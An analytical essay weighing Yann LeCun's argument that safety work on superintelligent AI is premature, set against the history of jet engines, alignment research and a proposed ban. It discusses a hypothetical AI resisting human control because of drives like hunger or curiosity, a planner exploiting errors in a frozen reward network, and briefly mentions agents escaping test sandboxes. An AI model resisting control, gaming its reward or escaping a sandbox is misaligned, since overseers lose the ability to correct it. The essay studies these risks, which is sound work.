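# LeCun's turbojet analogy: is it too early to make superintelligent AI safe?

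## What did LeCun say, and what is the argument?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that trying now to make superintelligent AI safe is like trying to make jet engines safe in the 1920s, before anyone had built one. Superintelligent AI would be much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. LeCun is mostly answering alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Many of them consider this work urgent.

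LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta when he first drew the comparison, and now works at AMI Labs, a start-up he founded.

A turbojet is a jet engine that compresses air, burns fuel in it and gets thrust from the exhaust, which also turns a turbine that drives the compressor. Most airliners today use turbofans, a later development of the turbojet, and LeCun uses "turbojet" loosely for both.

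### The comparison from 2019 to 2026

LeCun made this argument before he used the turbojet analogy. In a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, titled *Yann LeCun*, he said that people might one day hardwire limits into intelligent machines. But he found the question of what objectives to give a fully autonomous machine "a little too abstract" until somebody had some idea of how to design one.

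LeCun began comparing AI to aircraft in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that many AI safety discussions seemed "as speculative as discussions about airliner safety in 1890", and that arguments about risks and safety mechanisms were premature before there were basic designs and demonstrations of systems that could credibly reach human-level intelligence. In another post, he wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI was "like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920". That post also contained most of the reasoning he has used since. He argued that making AI safe would be "a process of iterative refinement", as it had been for cars and aeroplanes, and that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. Until someone had a "semi credible design", he wrote, the debate was about "the sex of angels", an old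 byword for pointless theology.

By 13 June 2023, when he spoke at a Meta press event in Paris, LeCun had changed the year to 1930. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he likened the worry to asking "in 1930, 'How are you going to make a turbojet safe?'" and added, "Turbojets were not invented yet in 1930". Another account of the event, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023), mentions that LeCun's father was an aeronautical engineer. It also reports that LeCun used the comparison hopefully, asking who in 1930 could have imagined crossing an ocean "in complete safety, at near the speed of sound".

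He made the 1930 comparison again that month in Toronto, where he was to argue at the Munk Debate that AI research poses no existential threat. In an interview with The Hub before the debate (Griffiths, 2023), he called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said nobody had yet invented an architecture capable of human-level AI, so demanding a safe one was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930".

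On 19 October 2023, two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Financial Times published an interview in which LeCun attacked regulation. The newspaper paraphrased him as comparing rules for the most advanced AI models to rules for jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had built a jet. It then quoted him directly as saying that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until there was a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning.

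In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligence, resigned and publicly warned that "We are getting long overdue in getting incredibly serious" about the implications of human-level AI (Fortune, 2024). LeCun responded by using the cat comparison again. He wrote that before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people, "we need to have the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat. News coverage mostly left out the rest of the post, which is available in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* and makes the turbojet comparison again. LeCun likened the concern to someone saying in 1925 that we urgently needed to control aircraft carrying hundreds of passengers over the oceans at near the speed of sound. Making long-haul jets safe, he wrote, required no "magical recipe" and took "decades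 of careful engineering and iterative refinements."

In June 2026, LeCun used the analogy in a reply to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, arguing that a ban now would be like banning jet engines in 1920.

### How well the years fit

Four dates in the engine's history are enough to check these versions. The French engineer Maxime Guillaume patented a turbojet in 1921 but never built it. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, filed his own patent in January 1930. The first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel He 178, flew in August 1939, and the British airline BOAC began the first jet passenger service in May 1952.

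On these dates 1890 and 1920 are safe choices. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane in 1890, and in 1920 even Guillaume's patent was a year off. The 1925 versions hold up too, since both concern passenger jets, which were 27 years away. The odd one is 1930. LeCun's remark that turbojets "were not invented yet" is true of working engines, the first of which ran in 1937, but Whittle's patent belongs to that very year. (The 2024 post has a slip of its own. It implies that by 1925 no aircraft had crossed the Atlantic non-stop, which John Alcock and Arthur Brown did in 1919. LeCun may have had Charles Lindbergh's solo flight of 1927 in mind.)

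The choice of date hardly affects the rhetoric, and LeCun could say 1920 every time. It matters a little more for his own test of when safety talk can begin, which requires a working design in the form of a credible plan or prototype. Guillaume's 1921 patent probably fails that test, since the compressors and alloys of the time were not good enough. Whittle's 1930 patent passes, at least in hindsight. So by LeCun's standard, people could have started discussing turbojet safety in 1930, nine years before the first turbojet flight and 22 years before jets carried paying passengers. Engineers did much of the work of making jets safe during that interval, and LeCun expects something like it for AI.

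### The argument in steps

Put together from the different versions, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Whether a machine is safe, and how to make it so, depends on the details of its design.
2. No working design for superintelligence exists.
3. Once one does exist, engineers will make it safe step by step, by building, testing at small scale, correcting failures and only then deploying widely.
4. So effort to make superintelligence safe is premature today.

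LeCun defends the point about details most clearly in TIME's 2023 interview, *Yann LeCun*. He said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes mechanical engineering and thermodynamics that few people understand. Listing imagined disasters is therefore no start on building a safe machine. This is a serious point, and an engineer could well find it compelling. A turbine blade fails from heat, fatigue or a flaw in the metal, and someone who doesn't know that the engine will have turbine blades can do little to prevent these failures.

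LeCun's claim that no design exists is about the current state of AI, but he has varied what the design would have to achieve. In the spring of 2023, he said there was no design for a system that could credibly reach human-level intelligence. To TIME, he said the missing thing was a "good design for a superintelligent AI system". By October, the standard was a system as capable as a cat. He uses cats as a standard because they have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, according to a Wall Street Journal interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He saw none of these in the leading AI systems of 2024, including Meta's, and he does not think large language models (LLMs), which learn first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks, are a route to human-level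 intelligence. Matching a cat is much easier than building a superintelligence, so if LeCun means the cat standard literally, the time for safety work would come well before anyone could build the dangerous machine.

LeCun's argument depends most on step-by-step engineering, which involves several further expectations. He expects progress to be gradual, and told Griffiths that superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He expects engineers to start with systems of the same general kind that are far less intelligent than people, and to run them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where someone can switch them off. He also expects failures along the way to be small enough to learn from, and people to stop if superintelligence cannot be built safely. His example is the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which engineers took seriously for a while and then abandoned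 as too dangerous. "[I]f you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said in Paris. The version of the analogy he gave to TIME supports only the step-by-step part of his argument. He said that people who think a slightly faulty superintelligence would seize control at once are picturing somebody in 1960 who builds the first transatlantic jet, skips the tests and puts a thousand passengers aboard.

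LeCun is not saying that the problem is unreal or easy. He has said there is "no question" that machines will eventually outsmart people, and he told Griffiths to expect a "difficult, arduous engineering project". He has also proposed a safety approach, objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to meet set objectives and stay within built-in guardrails.

"Premature" can mean that nobody can do the work yet, or that nobody needs to. The lack of a design supports the first claim, and the step-by-step nature of engineering supports the second. LeCun needs both to be true. If safety work cannot begin without a design, but there won't be time to correct mistakes afterwards, then the situation is alarming, and telling people to relax until a design exists would be bad advice. If there will be plenty of time, but some useful work is possible now, people could still reasonably choose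 to start early.

The turbojet analogy supports only part of this argument. Turbojet safety did depend on engineering details, and engineers achieved it gradually. But we can't determine from the history of aviation whether AI in 2026 still lacks a working design.

In the same interviews, LeCun often makes the separate argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, citing orangutans as an example, and that machines will have no such wish unless people build it in. This argument is about what a superintelligence would want, and either it or the turbojet argument could hold even if the other were false.

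### Three different conclusions

The four steps lead to a conclusion about safety research, which is the target of the 2023 posts, the Paris and Toronto remarks and the reply to Leike. But Leike's complaint was about urgency, and to answer it LeCun needs to estimate how long the gap between design and danger will be. He does so in the 2024 post, where he says AI will take years to become as smart as a cat and more years to match people. If the gap were two years, someone could accept everything he says about design and still want researchers to prepare. The history of jet engines also has no bearing on whether the research is worth its cost. Research costs little compared with the industry it studies, so even a modest chance of useful results might justify it, unless early work does harm or takes good people away from something better.

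LeCun gave the Financial Times further reasons for opposing regulation. He called regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive" because it would entrench the large companies and stifle competition, and he accused some of those companies of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He had made much the same complaint in Paris about proposals to license the training of very large models. Kahn points out that this position suited LeCun's employer, which was giving its own models away. These objections may be right, but they don't depend on whether a design for superintelligence exists, so the turbojet analogy adds little to them.

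The analogy does supply an order of events. In one of his 2023 posts, LeCun described how every new technology develops: a prototype, small trials, limited deployment, repairs, and then wider deployment, at which point governments set standards. This sequence counts against a particular law only if the law is aimed at AI that hasn't been designed yet, and many AI rules are aimed at systems already in use. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* made this objection, saying that LeCun had answered fears of extinction but left out biased models and disinformation. A rule about those resembles regulating the propeller aircraft of 1925, which were already flying and crashing. LeCun would also need to show that governments can write adequate rules quickly enough once the design appears.

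The point about design details is a strong objection to safety research but has almost no force against a ban, because people can forbid a technology without knowing how it works, as long as they can say what they are forbidding. A supporter of a ban can agree that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and offer that as the reason for banning it. LeCun's reply to Fukuyama therefore has to rest on the expectation that engineers will succeed and the judgement that the benefits lost would outweigh the danger avoided. It also needs some assurance that people could still stop later if the engineers failed. Banning jet engines in 1920 looks foolish because everyone knows how jet travel turned out, but LeCun and Fukuyama's side disagree about whether superintelligence would turn out as well.

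## Can safety work begin before the machine exists?

LeCun's first premise is that safety depends on the details of a design, so nobody can do much about it until a design exists. The history of alignment research gives this some support.

### Preparing for the wrong machine

For years, most theorists of superintelligence imagined a program that receives an explicit goal and pursues it as effectively as it can. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI, and in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he traced the danger of superintelligent AI to it. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a powerful machine pursuing an incomplete goal could do enormous damage. Theorists therefore worked on specifying a safe goal and on designing a goal-seeking machine that would let people switch it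 off.

Developers train LLMs to predict text and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, without ever writing in an overall goal. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) said that AI resembled aeronautics for most of its history, because researchers assembled systems from parts they understood and could usually predict what a modification would do. He said that deep learning ended that, and that with LLMs "we don't even know what their objectives are". Russell thinks this makes the situation worse, but it is a different problem from the one theorists had prepared for, and a sceptic could fairly say that their work addressed the wrong kind of machine.

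The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, produced much of the early theory. Its researchers studied idealised reasoners without assuming much about how anyone would build them. They asked, for example, how such an agent should make decisions or when it could trust a more capable successor. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the lines of work it had begun in 2017. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its staff now write proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

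LeCun can cite this as evidence that theoretical work goes slowly when there is no design to study. But MIRI became more alarmed, because it concluded that the problem was hard and time was short.

Another piece of evidence for LeCun comes from one of his critics, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. His main criticism of LeCun is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). In the comments below it, he grants that each way of building human-level AI has its own alignment problem, though the problems are related. He reads a good deal of research on aligning LLMs and mostly finds it irrelevant to his work, and he thinks one of his own recent posts would be "utterly useless" to people who work on LLMs. If results transfer this badly between two kinds of AI, researchers who don't know which kind is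 coming could waste a lot of effort.

Some of the older safety theory may still prove useful. Developers now also train LLMs by rewarding them for programs that run and proofs that pass a check, a method LeCun describes (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). A system trained to earn rewards is closer to the machine in that theory than one trained only to imitate text.

### Asteroids, meteors and fire alarms

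Several well-known replies to LeCun and other sceptics are about timing. They show that a distant danger can deserve attention now, which is a good answer to "it is too early to worry" but mostly does not address the turbojet comparison.

The earliest reply to LeCun came seven years before his turbojet comparison. In 2016, LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk was at least a few decades off. He compared the feared machine to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, agreed that any risk was that far off and pointed out that people who worried about AI had been saying so all along. He objected that LeCun had the wrong danger in mind, because these people feared a machine that would harm people incidentally while pursuing some ordinary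 goal, not a malevolent one. This exchange does not address whether anyone could do useful safety work in 2016.

Russell asks whether, if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, we would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. We would start at once, because nobody knows in advance how long a solution will take. Russell was answering the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

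After the Munk Debate, Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, similarly imagined a giant meteor due in 2123 and said that nobody would refuse to call it an existential threat. He considered the debaters' arguments about dates irrelevant because the motion had set no time limit. LeCun's debating partner, Melanie Mitchell, thought that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. Byrnes replied that 30 years is foreseeable, since people plan that far ahead for climate change, city building and retirement, and one American military programme has plans reaching into the 2080s. These examples have little force against LeCun, who by Byrnes's account allowed that human-level AI might arrive in five to 20 years.

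LeCun could accept all of this. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's mass and orbit, and engineers can start designing something to push it aside. With superintelligence, he objects, researchers have nothing to measure. An asteroid also arrives whether people want it or not, whereas LeCun expects people not to build an AI they find unsafe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, comes closer to the turbojet argument, although he wrote six years before LeCun made it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) responds to people who said that human-level AI was too far off for productive safety work to be possible. He argued that they were in effect proposing to wait for a signal, and that there would be no clear one. He noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, the physicist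 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one.

The title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors feigning indifference. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expects no event in AI to do the same. He lists the signs that leading researchers say would convince them human-level AI is near. One of these, seeing how to build it with the tools they have, is very close to LeCun's working design. Yudkowsky thinks it will be very late by then, especially for anyone outside the leading project.

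The turbojet's history supports him here. When Whittle took his idea to the Air Ministry, it consulted Alan Arnold Griffith, a government scientist who was himself working on gas turbines. Griffith was one of the few people in Britain qualified to recognise a working design, but he was unimpressed. The ministry judged the scheme impracticable, and in 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse for lack of a £5 fee. Anyone waiting for a credible design before thinking about jet safety would have kept waiting, even though a working design already existed.

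Yudkowsky is less convincing on whether early work can succeed. He mostly refers readers to three research agendas, two of them from MIRI, and adds that anyone who finds them worthless should spend two hours trying to think of something better. The agendas show that people have ideas, but not that the ideas will be useful. LeCun's premise is about usefulness, and the way to test it is to ask how much of the job people can finish early.

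### How much has to come first?

The share of safety work that can be done before a design exists can determine whether the work is finished in time. Suppose, for illustration, that making superintelligence safe takes S years of work, that researchers can do a fraction f of it before a design exists, and that irreversible danger begins D years after the design. If they wait for the design, they succeed only if S is at most D. If they finish that fraction beforehand, (1 − f)S years of work remain, and they succeed if that is at most D.

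Suppose safety work takes ten years and a machine enters use three years after it is designed. If the work starts only once the design exists, it finishes seven years late. Starting earlier solves the problem if at least 70% of the work can be done before the design exists, because no more than three years of work then remain. LeCun's premise amounts to saying that almost none of it can be done that early, in which case an early start gains nothing. But then his argument requires a long gap between design and use. The jet had such a gap. Whittle's patent came 22 years before the first passenger service, which left time for ten years of safety work even if none of it could be done before the patent.

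If f has an intermediate value, such as 0.3, an early start still leaves seven years of work to do in three. Early research helps, but it isn't enough, and the only remedy is to lengthen D by slowing the technology down. MIRI has come to roughly this position.

Nobody knows D for superintelligence, and it has varied widely among past technologies. Russell reminded the senators that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Physicists discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. That was a wartime crash programme, but AI companies also have plenty of money and are in a hurry.

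Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before deciding there is nothing to worry about. That is a reason to try early work even if f is probably small, though high stakes do not make f larger.

### Four cases of early work

Metal fatigue is the best example from jet engineering of safety research that began before the machine existed. From the 1850s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler loaded axles repeatedly and recorded how many cycles they survived. He showed that metal can fail under a repeated load much smaller than the one needed to break it in a single pull. In 1920, the year LeCun used in one version of his analogy, Griffith presented a theory of why small cracks spread, which later became the basis of fracture mechanics.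 Jet engineers had to understand both fatigue and cracks, so some turbojet safety research was already under way in 1920, although nobody would have called it that. This research did not prevent fatigue from causing crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner.

The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 is a weaker example, because Congress wrote it for propeller aircraft, which were already crashing. It set up federal aircraft registration, pilot licensing, airworthiness inspections and accident investigations. When jets arrived, regulators already had inspectors, legal powers and decades of accident reports. If safety includes institutions as well as engineering, people can build some of those institutions early by regulating the machines that already exist.

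The atomic bomb is the purest case. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Nobody had a working bomb design, and trial and error would have been too dangerous. Physicists could still do the calculation, because such a fire spreads only if the hot air produces energy faster than it radiates energy away. Even with assumptions chosen to favour ignition, they found that the losses were greater. Hans Bethe was convinced of this well before the Trinity test of July 1945. The answer depended on the physics of nitrogen and hardly at all on the bomb's design, so on this one question f was close to 1. Alignment researchers have no comparable result for superintelligence.

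The most relevant case comes from AI itself. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a system a goal that is hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to earn high scores from that network. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Jan Leike was a co-author, and LeCun made the turbojet analogy in 2024 in reply to a warning from him.

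OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT. Russell says that without it, the chatbot would have been prone to making racist remarks and advising people on suicide, and that with it, such answers became rarer but did not disappear. He calls such methods "highly porous". Still, safety researchers had developed a useful technique before the product that needed it existed. LeCun could reply that they developed it on neural networks that already existed, which is the sort of engineering he recommends. He would be right, but many alignment researchers do this same kind of work, so he can't both approve of it as engineering and dismiss it as premature.

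Across these cases, early work succeeded where the future machine had something in common with what already existed, such as the same metals, the same air or the same kind of network. So f is not zero, but it could still be well below 0.7, and successes like these are easier to remember than the schemes that failed.

### LeCun's own safety plan

LeCun has done some safety work in advance himself. He sketched objective-driven AI in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and LeCun (2023) presented it as a set of modules in slides for a talk at MIT. One module estimates the current state of the world. Another, the world model, predicts how that state would change if the system took a given action. A cost module scores each predicted future, with low scores for good ones, and the system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

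The safety of LeCun's system comes from the cost it minimises when choosing actions. Roughly, that cost is T + G, where T measures how far the predicted future is from completing the task and G is a penalty for crossing a guardrail, such as injuring someone. An LLM produces its answer one word at a time and may end up producing something harmful, whereas LeCun's system would reject a harmful plan before acting because the plan's cost would be high. In the position paper, the part of the cost module that sets basic drives is "hard-wired (immutable, non trainable)", so that learning cannot lead the system into bad behaviour.

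Byrnes accepts this general architecture as a plausible route to powerful AI, but objects that nobody knows what to put in its "cost" module. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger (for a robot, a low battery), pain and curiosity. Each gives the system a reason to resist human control, since people might leave it uncharged, damage it or bore it. Removing these three drives would not help much, because almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach with more power and no interruptions.

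LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer would build such a drive. People could label video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, and a network could learn from those labels to score new frames. The engineer would then freeze the network and install it in the cost module. But a roomful of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the machine, might score very well. The planner searches a huge range of possible actions for the lowest cost, so it will tend to find the places where the frozen network is wrong. A second network, which learns to forecast future costs, can fail in the same way. Making networks handle strange, deliberately chosen inputs is an unsolved problem.

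A commenter pointed out that the cost module would probably receive the world model's internal summary of a scene rather than the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease one of the problems, but said that people would then have to label summaries they couldn't read. Another response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture. Without a working machine to examine, a few people found specific flaws in a safety plan, corrected each other and suggested repairs.

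LeCun calls safety plans for an unbuilt machine premature, yet he offers one himself. He would probably answer that he at least starts from a design, with named parts and places for the guardrails, while other people argue about a superintelligence with no specified parts. That distinction is fair and clears him of hypocrisy, but it also undermines much of his first premise. He has grounds for saying that the system would be controllable only if his sketch is detailed enough to support claims about safety. If it is that detailed, Byrnes can examine those claims, and research on the cost module can start today.

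LeCun does seem to regard his vision paper as unfinished. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that people will remain the boss of systems that outperform them on individual problems. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) shows him just as confident that October. It's reasonable for a vision paper to leave gaps, and this one has them throughout. Byrnes thinks the gap about motives is different, because if researchers fill in everything else first, they will know how to build a capable machine but not how to make it friendly.

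### Banning a machine nobody has built

People can also make rules in advance. LeCun's June 2026 reply to Fukuyama was about an essay Fukuyama had shared by Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so governments should prohibit it until further notice.

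Miotti argues that governments should act now, while a ban can still be enforced. Training the most powerful systems takes a vast industrial effort that outsiders can see. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and data centres show up in satellite photographs. As algorithms improve and hardware shrinks, the effort needed will fall, and Miotti thinks that within a few years it might be too small to monitor. If so, governments that wait for a working design could be too late to enforce a ban.

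This has no parallel in LeCun's comparison to a ban on jet engines in 1920, because there was no equivalent supply chain to watch then. But Miotti's own precedent is not much better. Governments had already seen nuclear weapons work, and knew which materials to track, when they agreed to limit the weapons' spread.

The lack of a design also makes a ban hard to write. Russell, who favours strict regulation, told the Senate in 2023 that nobody could yet state a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. A treaty would therefore have to restrict something easier to measure, such as computing power, and would cover many harmless systems along with any dangerous ones. If LeCun is right that superintelligence will not come from LLMs, the treaty might even restrict LLMs and miss the technology that does lead to it.

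## Does superintelligence still lack a design, as the turbojet did in 1925?

If LLMs lead to superintelligence, engineers already have something like a working design, and LeCun's second premise is false. He has denied that they do since 2023, when he said in the TIME interview that LLMs are "actually an off-ramp" on the highway towards truly intelligent machines. He has since raised a reported $1 billion to build something else, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

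### What LeCun thinks LLMs lack

In March 2024, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLMs lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, or have only very primitive versions of them. He credits cats with all four abilities. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* collects the main passages, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports that he gave the same list in July 2025.

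On reasoning, LeCun objects that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. A hard question therefore gets no more computation than an easy one with an answer of the same length, whereas a person spends longer on the hard one. On planning, he points out that nobody plans a trip from New York to Paris by working out every muscle movement in advance. A traveller plans to reach the airport and catch a flight, then works out how to find a taxi, and fills in the rest on the way. LeCun says nobody knows how to train a machine to learn these levels of planning for itself.

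The complaint about reasoning now looks outdated. Since late 2024, developers have trained LLMs to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so harder problems do now get more computation. LeCun had told Fridman to expect, within a few years, systems that plan their answers, but he thought their blueprint would be "extremely different" from an LLM's. LLMs now do this planning, mostly without the new blueprint he expected.

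LeCun's complaint about LLMs and the physical world rests partly on a comparison of data. In 2024 he estimated that an LLM trains on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the LLM. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reported a later version in Chinese that November, in which he used 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each and an optic nerve that carries two megabytes a second. With those figures, the LLM and the child each take in about 10^14 bytes.

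The 50-fold gap has disappeared, mostly because LeCun now uses a figure for the optic nerve that is ten times lower. He still concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. With the quantities equal, he has to argue that sight supplies a kind of knowledge that text lacks. That may well be true, but developers now train their leading models on images as well as text.

LeCun has a better argument for why adding pictures doesn't solve the problem. A model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. Nobody can list every possible video frame that way. When a camera pans round a room, the earlier frames don't determine the texture of the carpet, and a model that tries to predict every pixel wastes computation on such details. LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, trains one network to reduce a scene to an abstract summary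 and another to predict the next summary. He says in LeCun and Manyika that the main difficulty is that the first network can end up producing the same summary for everything, which makes prediction trivial.

### The house cat

LeCun expects machines to reach dog-like or cat-like intelligence before AGI (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI), according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. By December 2025, he considered dog-level intelligence the hardest part of the problem, according to the episode notes for The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025).

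LeCun's argument draws on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Chess and integrals are easy for computers, but many things people do without thinking are hard for them. LeCun's examples are learning to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, and clearing the table and filling the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns at once.

The cat is a good measure of physical competence but a much less reliable sign of when to start safety work, because using it that way assumes that machines will acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did. Moravec's paradox is evidence that they won't. LeCun himself told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised and that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. Jet aircraft have been faster than every bird for decades, but none can land on a branch. If machine abilities develop this unevenly, a machine could outdo people at research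 or programming and still be unable to judge a jump.

LeCun could reply that a machine needs to predict the consequences of its actions before it can pursue any plan in the real world, so one without a cat's grasp of the world couldn't threaten anybody. But a machine that acts without foreseeing the consequences is dangerous in another way, and LeCun thinks so too. At Davos in January 2026, he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster", according to *The LLM Revolution Is Over, Physical AI Is Coming* (2026), a summary of the interview. (He was calmer about the agents that escaped their test environments later that year, which he blamed on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes when he spoke to Forlini.)

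### A conditional and a bet

In June 2023, LeCun told Griffiths that if scaling up LLMs led to human-level intelligence, the resulting systems would be "intrinsically unsafe". He did not expect this to happen, and thought people would eventually abandon LLMs.

He explained part of the reasoning to Fridman. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer stays acceptable 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Fine-tuning (further training on good answers) can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining prompts are so numerous that someone can always find one that produces nonsense.

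LeCun admitted that independence was "a very strong assumption", and it fails whenever a system can notice a mistake and go back. The point about unforeseen prompts doesn't depend on that assumption and is more worrying for safety.

Given that conditional, LeCun's reassurance about LLMs depends heavily on his forecast that they won't reach human level. By his reasoning, someone who gives them a one-in-five chance of reaching it should see the same chance that companies are on the way to an intrinsically unsafe machine. LeCun treats the chance as zero. In The Information Bottleneck episode, he applied the forecast to the industry's full set of methods, including synthetic data, human tutoring and new kinds of reinforcement learning, and said, "It's just never going to work." That makes his position easier to test, because no leading company now relies on scaling alone.

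LeCun sounded more relaxed about LLMs in Seoul on 12 October 2026. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reported him saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs to avoid dangerous answers, and that AI with proper safety standards is safer to build than a jet aircraft. This is consistent with his 2023 remark if fine-tuning is good enough for today's models but would fail for human-level AI. It fits less well with what he told Fridman, because the prompts that fine-tuning misses are a problem for today's models too. If LeCun now thinks those gaps are tolerable, he hasn't explained what changed.

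In 2023 LeCun told Griffiths that within five years, by June 2028, LLMs of this kind would disappear, replaced by more controllable systems that can reason and plan. With 18 months left, the leading companies still build their products around LLMs. LeCun might still claim he was right by definition, since he told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". It would be fairer to judge his prediction by the mechanism he objected to, and count it as wrong if the leading systems still produce their answers token by token in June 2028.

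### What year is it?

LeCun's forecasts can be matched to years in the turbojet's history. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes attributed to him a June 2023 forecast of five to 20 years. Nine months later, LeCun told Fridman that getting all the pieces to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He has been vaguer since. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), which covers his February appearance in New Delhi, gives no number. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had estimated five to 10 years that January.

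The table counts back from the first jet flight in 1939 and from the first jet passenger service in 1952. For LeCun's two forecasts, it also shows which year in jet history December 2026 would correspond to if he had not revised them.

| Forecast of human-level AI | Counting back from first flight | Counting back from passenger service |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun in June 2023, as Byrnes reads him: 5 to 20 years | 1919 to 1934 | 1932 to 1947 |
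| The same forecast in December 2026 | 1923 to 1938 | 1935 to 1950 |
| LeCun in March 2024: at least 10 years | 1929 or earlier | 1942 or earlier |
| The same forecast in December 2026 | 1932 or earlier | 1945 or earlier |
| Hassabis in January 2026: 5 to 10 years | 1929 to 1934 | 1942 to 1947 |

The turbojet's first flight is the more natural match for the first human-level machine, and on that reading 1925 falls comfortably within LeCun's 2023 range. But the versions of his analogy that used 1925 were about passenger jets, and by that measure 1925 is at least seven years too early for his own forecast.

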